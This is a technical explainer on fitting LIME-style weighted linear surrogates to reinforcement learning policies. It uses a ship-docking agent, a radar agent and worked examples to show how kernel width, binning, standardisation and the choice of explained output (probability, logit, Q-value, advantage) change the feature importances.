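# Local linear surrogate explanations of reinforcement learning policies

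## Policies, single decisions and surrogate models

A local linear surrogate is a small linear model that approximates a larger model near one chosen input, to show which parts of that input the larger model's output depended on. Here the larger model is a policy from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation. Most policies today are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's internal numbers why it chose an action. The surrogate method uses only the policy's inputs and outputs. It samples situations close to the one in question, records what the policy would do in each, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving closer situations more weight. The equation's coefficients are the explanation. The best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations),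 dates from 2016. It was designed for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and other researchers later applied it to policies.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At each time step the agent receives a state, which is a list of numbers or an image that describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. OpenAI's primer *Part 1* notes that an agent often has only a partial view of the world, which is strictly called an "observation", but that the literature tends to call this a "state" as well.

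Training teaches the agent to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over time. In a common formulation, a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. An agent that maximises return will accept a poor reward now for a better one later, so its action may seem odd to a person who watches only a single step.

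The running example is the simulated ship in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), which steers itself to its berth in a model of Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. Its state has nine components: the distance to the berth along the ship's two axes, the error in its heading, three velocities (forward, sideways and turning), the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and a flag for contact with an obstacle. Its action has five components: the force and angle of each of two swivelling thrusters at the stern, and the sideways force of a tunnel thruster at the bow.

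The reward for this vessel has four terms. One rewards closeness to the berth, another rewards the right heading once the vessel is near, and a third heavily penalises approaching or touching an obstacle. That penalty discouraged the agent from coming alongside, because the berth lies at the quay and the quay counts as an obstacle, so the designers added a fourth term that rewards reducing the distance. The learned behaviour close to the quay is therefore a compromise between conflicting terms, and the thruster command at any one moment does not show which term influenced it most.

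### What a policy network outputs

The form of a policy network's output depends on the kind of action. When the agent chooses from a finite set of actions, as in an Atari game, the network can produce one number per action, which the softmax function then converts into probabilities that sum to one. OpenAI likens such a policy to a classifier over actions, and this similarity is why a method designed for classifiers might also work on policies. When the action is continuous, the network outputs its components directly. The docking network produces five numbers between −1 and 1, which correspond to forces in kilonewtons and angles in degrees. Some continuous policies instead output an average action, to which the agent adds random noise.

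Other networks estimate how good each action is. Take a game character at the edge of a gap, with a choice between jumping and waiting. If it jumps and then follows its policy, its expected return is 10; if it waits and then follows its policy, its expected return is 6. These are the Q-values of the two actions in that state. Suppose further that the policy jumps three times out of four. The state value, V, is the expected return of the state itself, and it equals the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value:

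A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Jumping has an advantage of +1 and waiting an advantage of −3.

Explaining an action's Q-value can give a different result from explaining its advantage. For example, suppose a shield adds 5 to the character's expected return whatever it does next, without changing its probabilities of jumping and waiting. Both Q-values and the state value rise by 5, while the advantages stay at +1 and −3. An explanation of the Q-value of jumping would therefore rank the shield as important, while an explanation of the advantage would give it no weight. Anyone who fits a surrogate to a policy must therefore specify which number it approximates, called the explained output.

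Three training algorithms come up often in this literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy network directly and limits how far a single update can move it; it produced the docking agent.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a continuous action and another to estimate that action's Q-value, which guides the training of the policy.

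### Why ask about one action

Suppose the vessel is thirty metres from the quay and the network sets one stern thruster to hard reverse. It may be responding to the distance from the quay, to leftover sideways speed or to an error in heading. Whoever is responsible for the ship would want to know which, because braking for the quay is sound seamanship, while the same response to a trivial heading error would suggest a fault. Inspecting the network does not reveal the reason, because the docking policy has two hidden layers of 400 units each, or about 166,000 adjustable numbers if the layers are fully connected. These were set over some six million steps of simulated training.

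Gjærum and colleagues distinguish two users of explanations. A developer works in a simulator, with time and mathematical tools, and looks for edge cases where the policy misbehaves. A seafarer on board has to decide whether to take over, with little time, other displays to watch and a personal stake in the outcome. They propose a separate display for each. The developer sees the importance of each input at every step, while the seafarer sees the inputs merged into distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. They also warn that a high importance for velocity means that velocity played a large part in the command, not that the vessel is moving fast.

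Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that explaining a decision by its current inputs ignores the agent's expected future actions, so a human supervisor cannot use the explanation to decide whether to trust the system. They instead group the states that the agent treats alike and draw the policy as a graph, with a probability on each transition between groups. The objection has merit because policies maximise return over many steps. The ship may reverse now in order to swing its stern in later, and a ranking of the nine current inputs will not reveal that. If the ranking is accurate, however, it is still useful for examining a single decision. A seafarer who must decide about the present manoeuvre needs to know which inputs the command responds to, and a developer who finds an irrelevant input at the top of the list has found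 a fault regardless of the later steps.

### Surrogates and fidelity

An explanation is post hoc if it is produced after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program. This is usually called intrinsic explainability, the term used in *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives. The restriction limits how complex the policy can be, which is why post hoc methods exist.

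A post hoc method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it needs something from inside the model. Integrated gradients, which Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) discuss alongside LIME in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, is model-specific because it adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input to the input being explained. Saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential parts of an image, can be of either type, depending on how they are computed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) classes them as model-specific because they require gradients. Many do, but a researcher can also compute one for any model by blurring patches of the image and recording how the output changes.

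A local explanation concerns one output, here one action in one state, while a global explanation concerns the whole policy. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, obstacle distance might strongly affect the vessel's commands beside the quay but hardly affect them in open water, so its importance in one state is a poor guide to its average importance. An explanation can also fall between local and global by covering a group of similar states.

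A surrogate model is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, whether or not those outputs are correct. A good surrogate for a bad policy therefore reproduces the bad actions. In a worked example in *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, a decision tree at most three levels deep learns from the labels a neural network predicted rather than the true labels. This tree is a global surrogate. To build a local one, the user generates a neighbourhood of cases around the case of interest and fits the simple model to them. The resulting explanation is valid only for that case.

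*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local surrogate method, to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction, and applied it to text and image classifiers. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can check the list against medical knowledge.

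Fidelity is how closely the surrogate, or the importances a person reads from it, match what the policy does. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate must match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. They note that a surrogate can do this without matching the model elsewhere. They also want the explanation to be short, because no user can take in hundreds of weights, but a shorter equation usually fits less well.

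Researchers measure fidelity in several ways. Gjærum and colleagues approximated the docking network with a linear model tree, a decision tree with a linear equation in each leaf. They compared the outputs of the tree and the network in the same states, the forces those outputs would produce on the vessel, the paths each steered from the same starting point, and the rewards each collected. Paths and rewards make sense as tests because the tree covers the whole harbour and can steer the vessel. A surrogate for one state cannot steer a whole path, so researchers have to measure its fidelity by comparing outputs in nearby states, or by changing the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the policy's action changes.

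Those two checks can give different results. On the final approach, the distance to the berth and the distance to the nearest obstacle shrink together. If the sampled states preserve that correlation, an equation with all its weight on the berth distance will predict the thruster command about as well as one with all its weight on the obstacle distance, so a low prediction error is not enough to show which inputs mattered.

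### Where local linear surrogates sit among the methods

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, selected through 2024, and sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Local linear surrogates explain single actions and belong with the methods that rank the features of the current state. Other single-action methods describe the action's expected outcome, for instance by splitting its Q-value by type of reward, and these partly address Topin and Veloso's complaint about the missing future. The table lists the main groups of feature-ranking methods and the number of works Saulières found for each.

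| Method | How it finds the inputs that mattered | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | A module in the network gives more weight to some regions of the image | 15 |
| Perturbation-based saliency maps | Blur or mask part of the image and record the effect on the output | 10 |
| Gradient-based saliency maps | Trace the gradient of the chosen action back through the network | 7 |
| SHAP | Estimate each input's Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other inputs | 13 |
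| LIME | Fit a distance-weighted linear model to the policy's outputs near the state | 3 |
| Counterfactual states | Construct a similar state in which the agent would act differently | 5 |

Perturbation-based saliency is closely related to LIME. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blurred an Atari image around one location at a time and measured how the policy and the value estimate changed. LIME instead alters many inputs at once and uses regression to estimate how much each one contributed.

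Three works is a small number for a method as well known as LIME. Dethise and colleagues (2019) used it to explain an agent's individual decisions and its overall behaviour, Kotevska and colleagues (2020) applied it to a controller for heating and air conditioning, and Li and colleagues (2022) added it to a defence against prolonged network intrusions. This count understates the use of local linear models, because five of the SHAP works use Kernel SHAP, which also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for altered inputs but chooses the weights differently. Surrogates for whole policies are more common than either. Saulières lists 34, and half of them are decision trees.

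Of the 238 works in the survey that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. If LIME and SHAP rank the vessel's inputs differently, a developer will find little in the other 183 to help choose between them.

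## Fitting a weighted linear model around one state

LIME fits a standard regression to the policy's outputs. Two people explaining the same action can still get different feature importances if they choose different ways to alter the state or different limits on how far a sample can be from it and still count.

### The procedure

Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, write out the steps for a trained policy. Their agent controls a radar. In every 2.5-second cycle it divides the time between tracking up to five targets and scanning for new ones. Its state has 16 components, including each target's estimated position and a cost that rises as the tracking gets less precise. To explain one of its decisions, a user takes these steps:

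1. Choose the state to explain.
2. Draw perturbed states by adding normally distributed noise to every input independently. Lu and colleagues drew 10,000, and set the noise for each input according to how much that input varied while the trained agent was running.
3. Feed each perturbed state to the policy and record the explained output, such as the tracking time for one target.
4. Give each perturbed state a kernel weight that falls with its distance d from the explained state. In the 2016 paper on LIME this weight is exp(−d²/width²).
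5. Fit the linear equation that minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on its coefficients.
6. Read the coefficients, called surrogate weights from here on, as the importance of the inputs.

The kernel width sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the explained state. The explained state has a weight of 1, a sample one width away has a weight of 0.37, and a sample two widths away has a weight of 0.02.

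The network only computes its outputs for the perturbed states, and the agent never acts on them, so the user needs no simulator at this stage. The running time depends on the number of samples and the time per evaluation. Using 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

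### The objective and its solution

Ribeiro and colleagues define the method more generally than these steps suggest. The explanation of a state s is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the explained output as a function of the state, and π is the kernel centred on s. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near s. The term Ω measures how complex g is, for instance the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear equation. The user chooses the family of models from which g comes. For a linear surrogate, g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ, they use the weighted squared error over the perturbed states zᵢ:

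L = Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

The lime package, the Python software that accompanies the paper, uses ridge regression by default. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ(β₁² + … + βₙ²), where λ is a constant that sets its strength. The solution has a closed form:

β = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Each row of Z holds one perturbed state, and y holds the policy's outputs. W is the diagonal matrix of kernel weights, and I is the identity matrix. The formula assumes the user has already subtracted the weighted average from y and from each column of Z, so it omits the intercept β₀. ZᵀWy measures how strongly each input varies with the output. The inverse adjusts for the spread of each input and for correlations between inputs.

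### A policy with two inputs

An example policy has one continuous action, a = tanh(3x + v), where x is position and v is velocity. The tanh function is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the action is bounded, like a thruster command. The state to explain is x = 0.2, v = −0.1, where a = tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462.

Because the formula is known, we can calculate the correct answer for very small changes. The slope of tanh at 0.5 is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786. The action therefore changes by 3 × 0.786 = 2.36 per unit of x and by 0.79 per unit of v.

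This example uses nine fixed queries to keep the arithmetic short, whereas LIME would draw its samples at random. The queries are the state itself and the eight states in which either x or v is higher or lower by 0.1 or 1.

| Query | 3x + v | Action | Kernel weight, width 0.3 | Kernel weight, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 0.5 | 0.462 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.895 | 0.990 |
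| x − 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.895 | 0.990 |
| x + 1 | 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.000015 | 0.368 |
| x − 1 | −2.5 | −0.987 | 0.000015 | 0.368 |
| v + 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.895 | 0.990 |
| v − 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.895 | 0.990 |
| v + 1 | 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.000015 | 0.368 |
| v − 1 | −0.5 | −0.462 | 0.000015 | 0.368 |

The queries are symmetric around the state and never change both inputs at once, so the closed form splits into a separate formula for each input. Without a penalty, and with δ for the signed change in the input, it is

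surrogate weight = Σ πδa / Σ πδ²

The denominator is the same for x and v. With a width of 0.3 it is 2 × 0.895 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.000015 × 1² = 0.01793. The surrogate weights are then:

- for x, [0.895 × 0.1 × (0.664 − 0.197) + 0.000015 × (0.998 + 0.987)] / 0.01793 = 0.04179 / 0.01793 = 2.33
- for v, [0.895 × 0.1 × (0.537 − 0.380) + 0.000015 × (0.905 + 0.462)] / 0.01793 = 0.01408 / 0.01793 = 0.79

Both are close to the true slopes. The one for x falls slightly short because even the nearest samples are 0.1 away, where the curve has already begun to bend.

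With a width of 1 the denominator is 2 × 0.990 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.368 × 1² = 0.756, and the surrogate weights are:

- for x, (0.046 + 0.730) / 0.756 = 1.03
- for v, (0.016 + 0.503) / 0.756 = 0.69

With the same policy and nine queries, x now has one and a half times the weight of v instead of three times, because the distant samples supply 97% of the denominator at the larger width, compared with 0.2% at the smaller one. Changing x by 1 shifts 3x + v by 3, far into the flat part of the curve, where most of the shift has no effect on the action, while changing v by 1 shifts the sum by only 1 and stays largely on the steep part.

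Both ratios are correct, but for changes of different sizes. For a change of a few hundredths, x matters three times as much as v, and for a change of about one unit, it matters one and a half times as much. An engineer worried about small errors in the position sensor needs the narrow kernel, while one who wants to know why the agent acts differently in two well-separated states is better served by the wide one. If a bar chart of surrogate weights omits the kernel width, readers can't tell which size of change the weights describe.

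In this example only the ratio changes, because raising x or v always raises the action. If raising an input moves the action one way near the state and the opposite way further from it, a wider kernel can reverse the sign of that input's weight. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a different neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations.

The lime package returns two figures that help to detect a poor fit. The first is R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The second is the surrogate's output for the explained state. In the example, the true action is 0.46. At width 0.3, R² is 0.99 and the surrogate's output is 0.45. At width 1, R² is 0.87 and the output is 0.37. The output shows the poor fit more clearly here, since many users would accept an R² of 0.87.

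The arithmetic above left out the ridge penalty, which in this example adds λ to the denominator. Nine samples are too few to outweigh the penalty, so with the package's default of λ = 1, the weight of x would fall from 2.33 to 0.04 at width 0.3, and from 1.03 to 0.44 at width 1. The weight of v would shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking of the two inputs would stay the same, but a reader would conclude that neither had much effect.

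The package draws 5,000 samples for tabular data, and with that many the penalty hardly matters. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, could not distinguish the default results from those of an unpenalized regression. When they raised λ to 1,000, the coefficients shrank visibly towards zero. They add that the penalty matters again when the kernel is narrow, because the kernel weights move towards zero while the penalty stays the same. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for a linear model and normal noise centred on the explained case, the effect of the penalty vanishes as the number of samples grows.

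### How wide the default kernel is

The same kernel width gives different weights in the 2016 paper and in the software, so reproducing an explanation requires the formula as well as the width. The package's source code, which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* copies, takes the square root of the paper's kernel, giving exp(−d²/(2 × width²)). A sample one width away therefore has a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37, and a given width reaches about 1.4 times as far as in the paper. Lu and colleagues also use the square-root form, with a width of 2.5.

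For tabular data, the LIME package's documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, because distances grow with the number of inputs. If the user measures every input in standard deviations and adds noise of one standard deviation to each, the average squared distance from the explained state is n for n inputs. With nine inputs and a fixed width of 1, a typical sample would have a kernel weight of exp(−9/2) = 0.01, and a handful of unusually close samples would determine the fit. The default width for nine inputs is 2.25, which raises the typical weight to 0.41. The typical weight is the same for any number of inputs, because the default width grows in proportion to the distances. DEEL-AI, which publishes another implementation, also advises users to adapt the width to the size of the input, because otherwise all kernel weights may be close to zero.

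A kernel weight of 0.41 for a typical sample also means that the default neighbourhood is large. Such a sample differs from the explained state by about one standard deviation in every input, yet has two fifths of that state's influence. Suppose the docking vessel is 30 metres from the nearest obstacle, and this distance has a standard deviation of 100 metres across the recorded voyages. Noise of that size would give 38% of the perturbed states an impossible negative distance. The policy network would still return a command for each of these states, and the regression would use it.

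Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, object that arbitrary perturbation uses the surrogate's limited capacity on states that do not matter. Smaller noise would reduce the problem. SLDS LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* describes drawing the samples close to the explained case from the start, so that the sampling replaces the kernel, and cites Laugel and colleagues (2018) as preferring this approach. The user still has to decide what counts as near, but does so by choosing the size of the noise instead of the kernel width.

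### Numerical inputs: noise or bins

The lime package was written for tabular data, and it calculates the mean and spread of each input from a table the user supplies. A reinforcement learning agent has no such table, so the user has to record states while the agent runs. Lu and colleagues did this in various simulated radar environments. The choice of recordings affects the explanation, because recordings of calm-weather voyages alone will produce smaller perturbations than recordings that include storms.

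The package's defaults also differ from the procedure described above. It adds noise around the explained state only if the user turns off the sorting of values into bins and sets the noise to be centred on that state. Without the second change, the package centres the noise on the average of the recorded data. For a vessel about to touch the quay, samples around the average state would mostly lie out in the harbour.

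With the default settings, the package replaces each number with a range. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how this works:

1. Divide the recorded values of each input into four bins with equal numbers of cases, and note which bin the explained state falls into.
2. For each perturbed state, pick one of the four bins at random for every input, and draw a value within it from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
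3. Feed these values to the model.
4. For the regression, replace each value with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the explained state and with 0 if it does not.

The resulting explanation has entries such as "forward speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second", which people find easier to read than a slope. Inputs with a few fixed values, such as the docking vessel's contact flag, also become 1 if the sample has the same value as the explained state and 0 if not.

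When the inputs are binned, the squared distance between a perturbed state and the explained state is the number of inputs that fall in different bins. This distance ignores where a value lies within its bin, so a value just across a boundary counts as farther away than a more distant value in the same bin. With nine continuous inputs, a perturbed state matches the explained state on 2.25 of them on average, and about one sample in 262,000 matches on all nine. A sample that matches on none still has a kernel weight of 0.41, so the kernel does little to make the fit local.

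The sign of a surrogate weight also has a different meaning from the sign of a slope. The weight compares the average action inside the current bin with the average action outside it. Suppose the action equals one normally distributed input, measured in standard deviations from its average, so that the slope is 1 everywhere. From the lowest bin to the highest, the surrogate weight is about −1.69, −0.43, 0.43 and 1.69. The policy responds to the input in the same way everywhere, but it gets four different importances, two of them negative. The negative sign means that low values go with a low action, and a reader who mistook the weight for a slope would conclude that raising the input lowers the action.

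Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two states that share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. If the lowest quarter of recorded berth distances runs from 0 to 50 metres, the package gives essentially the same explanation for a command at 45 metres as for one at 5 metres when the other inputs stay in their bins. Docking agents have to change their behaviour within that range, so noise centred on the state is usually the better choice for control problems.

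Both ways of sampling perturb each input independently of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two inputs may be highly correlated in the data but uncorrelated in the samples. For the vessel on its final approach, this produces states in which the berth is ten metres away and the nearest obstacle two hundred, which is impossible because the quay at the berth is itself an obstacle.

### Images: superpixels on or off

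A policy that plays a video game from the screen receives tens of thousands of pixel values. Changing one of them would rarely affect the action, and a list of pixel weights would be unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They describe each perturbed image by a list with a 1 for each patch left unchanged and a 0 for each patch painted grey, so the list for the image being explained is all ones.

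Each sample is drawn by first picking at random how many patches to keep and then picking which ones. The model receives the full image with the other patches in grey, and its output is recorded. The surrogate is fitted to these outputs, but its input is a list of ones and zeros marking which patches are visible. Each surrogate weight therefore estimates how much the output changes when a patch is visible instead of grey.

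The package draws 1,000 samples per image by default, with a kernel width of 0.25. It measures the cosine distance between the two lists, which depends on the share of patches that remain. When half the patches are grey, the distance is 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29, and the square-root kernel gives the sample a weight of 0.50.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this representation cannot capture some behaviour, such as that of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The colour is everywhere in the image, so no combination of visible and grey patches can express the rule. A policy that slows a car when the whole scene gets darker would raise the same difficulty. They also note that, for any type of input, there may be no linear surrogate that matches the model if it is strongly non-linear even close to the explained case. They suggest estimating the fit on the perturbed samples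 and showing the result to the user.

### Keeping only a few inputs

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients but rarely makes any exactly zero, so on its own it does not shorten an explanation. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of non-zero weights to K. Finding the best K inputs exactly would mean comparing every combination, and there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 superpixels from 50.

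"Why Should I Trust You?" uses an approximation called K-LASSO. Lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. At a very high penalty all the coefficients are zero, and as the penalty falls, inputs begin to get nonzero coefficients. K-LASSO keeps the first K of these inputs and refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares, because the Lasso penalty would otherwise leave them too small.

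The package offers Lasso as an option, but by default it adds inputs one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. If the user asks for more, it fits all the inputs once and keeps those with the largest product of surrogate weight and input value. After selecting the inputs, it fits the equation again with only those inputs, so a weight can change when the user asks for a longer list. If two inputs vary together and only one is selected, its weight can include part of the other's effect.

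### Reading a surrogate weight

When the user adds noise to numerical inputs, a surrogate weight is a slope. A positive weight means that the explained output rises with the input within the kernel's neighbourhood, not that the action is good. For a continuous action, the sign also depends on how the designers defined its scale. If negative thruster values mean reverse, a positive weight for berth distance means that the vessel reverses less hard when it is further from the berth.

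A weight's unit is the output's unit divided by the input's unit, such as kilonewtons per metre for a thruster force and a distance. Weights in different units are not comparable. In the tanh example, recording x in centimetres instead of metres would reduce its true slope from 2.36 to 0.0236 and make v appear to matter far more, although the policy would be unchanged.

The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input. Suppose the standard deviation across the recorded states is 0.1 for x and 0.5 for v. The true slopes become 2.36 × 0.1 = 0.24 for x and 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.39 for v. The policy is three times as sensitive to x per unit, but v ranks first because it varies five times as much. The order of importance therefore depends partly on which states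 the user recorded.

Standardising also affects the distances in the kernel. Without it, a difference of one metre counts as much as a difference of one metre per second. When the user turns binning off, the lime package standardises numerical inputs for both the distances and the regression. Lu and colleagues divide every component of the radar state by ten million to keep the network's inputs small. This leaves positions and tracking costs in different units, so the weights of the regression as they write it do not rank the two kinds of input on a common scale.

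A slope also differs from a contribution, which is the slope multiplied by the input's value minus a reference value. With the narrow kernel's weights and a reference of zero for both inputs, the contribution of x is 2.33 × 0.2 = 0.47, and that of v is 0.79 × (−0.1) = −0.08. Raising v would raise the action, but the contribution of v is negative because its current value is below zero, which lowers the action. Changing the reference for x to 0.2 would make its contribution zero but leave its slope at 2.33.

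Suppose the docking vessel's heading is perfect, but the thruster command would change sharply with any error. Heading error then has a large slope but, with a reference of zero, makes no contribution. The slope is useful to a developer testing how the policy responds to a faulty compass, while a seafarer asking why the thruster is in reverse now needs the contribution. A display that lists heading error first could mislead the seafarer.

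When the lime package shortens a list of inputs by the product of weight and value, it uses the standardised value, which is zero for an input at its average. It therefore selects inputs by their contribution relative to the average state, but it reports their slopes and sorts the list by the size of the slope. An input with a steep slope can be left out only because its value in the explained state is average. This can happen with the radar agent, which has 16 inputs, but not with the docking vessel, which has nine, because the package keeps up to ten by default.

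## From classifiers to policies

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that LIME works for policy networks as well as for classifiers. But with a policy, the user often has to choose which of several numbers to explain, and the ranking of the inputs can depend on that choice.

### Labels, probabilities and logits

Suppose the agent with the tanh policy now has to choose between acting and waiting. It acts with probability p = (1 + tanh(3x + v)) / 2, which is 0.73 in the state x = 0.2, v = −0.1. The user could fit the surrogate to any of three numbers:

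- a yes/no label, which is 1 if acting is the more probable choice (3x + v is above 0) and 0 otherwise
- the probability p
- the difference between the two actions' logits, which are the numbers that the softmax function converts into probabilities; here it equals 6x + 2v

The same nine queries as before, without a penalty, give these surrogate weights:

| Explained output | x, width 0.3 | v, width 0.3 | x, width 1 | v, width 1 |
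|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probability | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Difference between logits | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

With the label, the threefold difference between the inputs disappears. Only two queries return 0, one lowering x by 1 and the other lowering v by 1, and they have the same kernel weight. At width 1, each input gets 0.368 / 0.756 = 0.49. At width 0.3, each gets 0.000015 / 0.01793 = 0.0008, and a reader would conclude that neither input matters.

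Part of the problem is the small number of queries. The action changes once x falls by 0.17 or v falls by 0.5, and thousands of random samples would include many states between these limits. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a kernel width of 0.3, the surrogate's weights would be about 1.36 and 0.45, restoring the ratio. But at a width of 0.05, both would drop below 0.001, because almost no sample with a noticeable kernel weight lies across the boundary. A label is therefore a poor choice when the policy is far from switching actions.

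In such a state it may be more useful to report how far each input has to move before the action changes, here 0.17 for x and 0.5 for v. *STACHE* (2025) takes this approach for environments with discrete states. It uses exact search to find concrete alternative states, and contrasts them with the importance scores from LIME and SHAP.

Probabilities keep more information than labels, but they flatten out when the policy is nearly certain. With two actions, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit difference. This factor is 0.20 at p = 0.73 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the surrogate weights of a very confident decision are all small. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used logits for the saliency maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* because logits gave sharper maps than the softmax output.

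A single logit can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that shifts every logit equally can therefore have a large effect on the chosen action's logit and none on the choice. Taking the difference between two logits removes this shared effect.

The lime package returns one explanation for every class. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of action as classification, so they get one explanation per available action. If the surrogates approximate probabilities and use the same samples and inputs, each input's weights add up to zero across the actions. In the example at width 0.3, the weights for waiting are −1.17 and −0.39.

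### What a Q-value includes

A DQN agent outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so an explanation can highlight inputs that raise the value of every action, like the shield in the earlier example. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that people who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore this.

For example, a game character can go left or right. Its remaining health is h, and x is how far it stands to the right of a coin. The network's estimates are:

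Q(left) = 10h + x

Q(right) = 10h − x

Suppose a character with health h can go left or right, with Q(left) = 10h + x and Q(right) = 10h − x. Health raises both values equally, so the character goes left whenever x is above 0, regardless of h. Yet a surrogate for Q(left) gives h a weight of 10 and x a weight of 1, which makes health look like the main reason for the action. The surrogate fits perfectly because Q(left) is linear, so a perfect R² does not rule out this problem. A surrogate for Q(left) − Q(right) = 2x gives h a weight of 0 and x a weight of 2, correctly identifying x as the input that decides the action.

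The imbalance can be even larger in real agents. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best actions' Q-values was only about 0.04 on average. An input that changes the state value by 1% would therefore shift every Q-value by almost four times that gap.

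*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of all White's moves by roughly the same amount. Two earlier methods, one based on changes in the Q-value and the other on changes in the policy and the state value, both marked White's queen as important. A linear surrogate for the Q-value would also mark it as important.

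In Atari games, the score on the screen can have a similar effect. Huber and colleagues note that it is a good indicator of the state value, and all but one of the methods they tested, including LIME, regularly highlighted it. The exception was SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score as relevant.

A surrogate for a Q-value can help explain why the network expects a high return, but not necessarily why it prefers one action to another. Wang and colleagues show how much the answers can differ in Enduro, a driving game. The part of their network that estimates the state value was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The part that compares actions was sensitive to the image mainly when a car was immediately ahead. The Q-value combines the outputs of both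 parts, so an explanation of it would mix what influences each.

The scale of Q-values also varies between states. Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man agent had values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. A surrogate weight of 5 could be very large in one state and modest in another, so users have to normalise the weights before comparing explanations across states.

### Advantages and differences between actions

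The advantage removes the state value, but it is uninformative for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The state value then equals that Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero, as Wang and colleagues point out. In the coin example, the advantage of going left is zero in every perturbed state where left remains the best action. If no sample crosses the boundary, all the surrogate weights are zero.

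Wang and colleagues' dueling network has separate outputs labelled "value" and "advantage", which seem convenient for explaining a policy. In all their reported experiments, the network subtracts the average advantage over the actions instead of the maximum, because this made training more stable. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) shows that the two outputs are actually the mean Q-value and each action's deviation from it. The deviation isn't zero for the best action, so a surrogate can approximate it, but it depends on actions the agent would never take.

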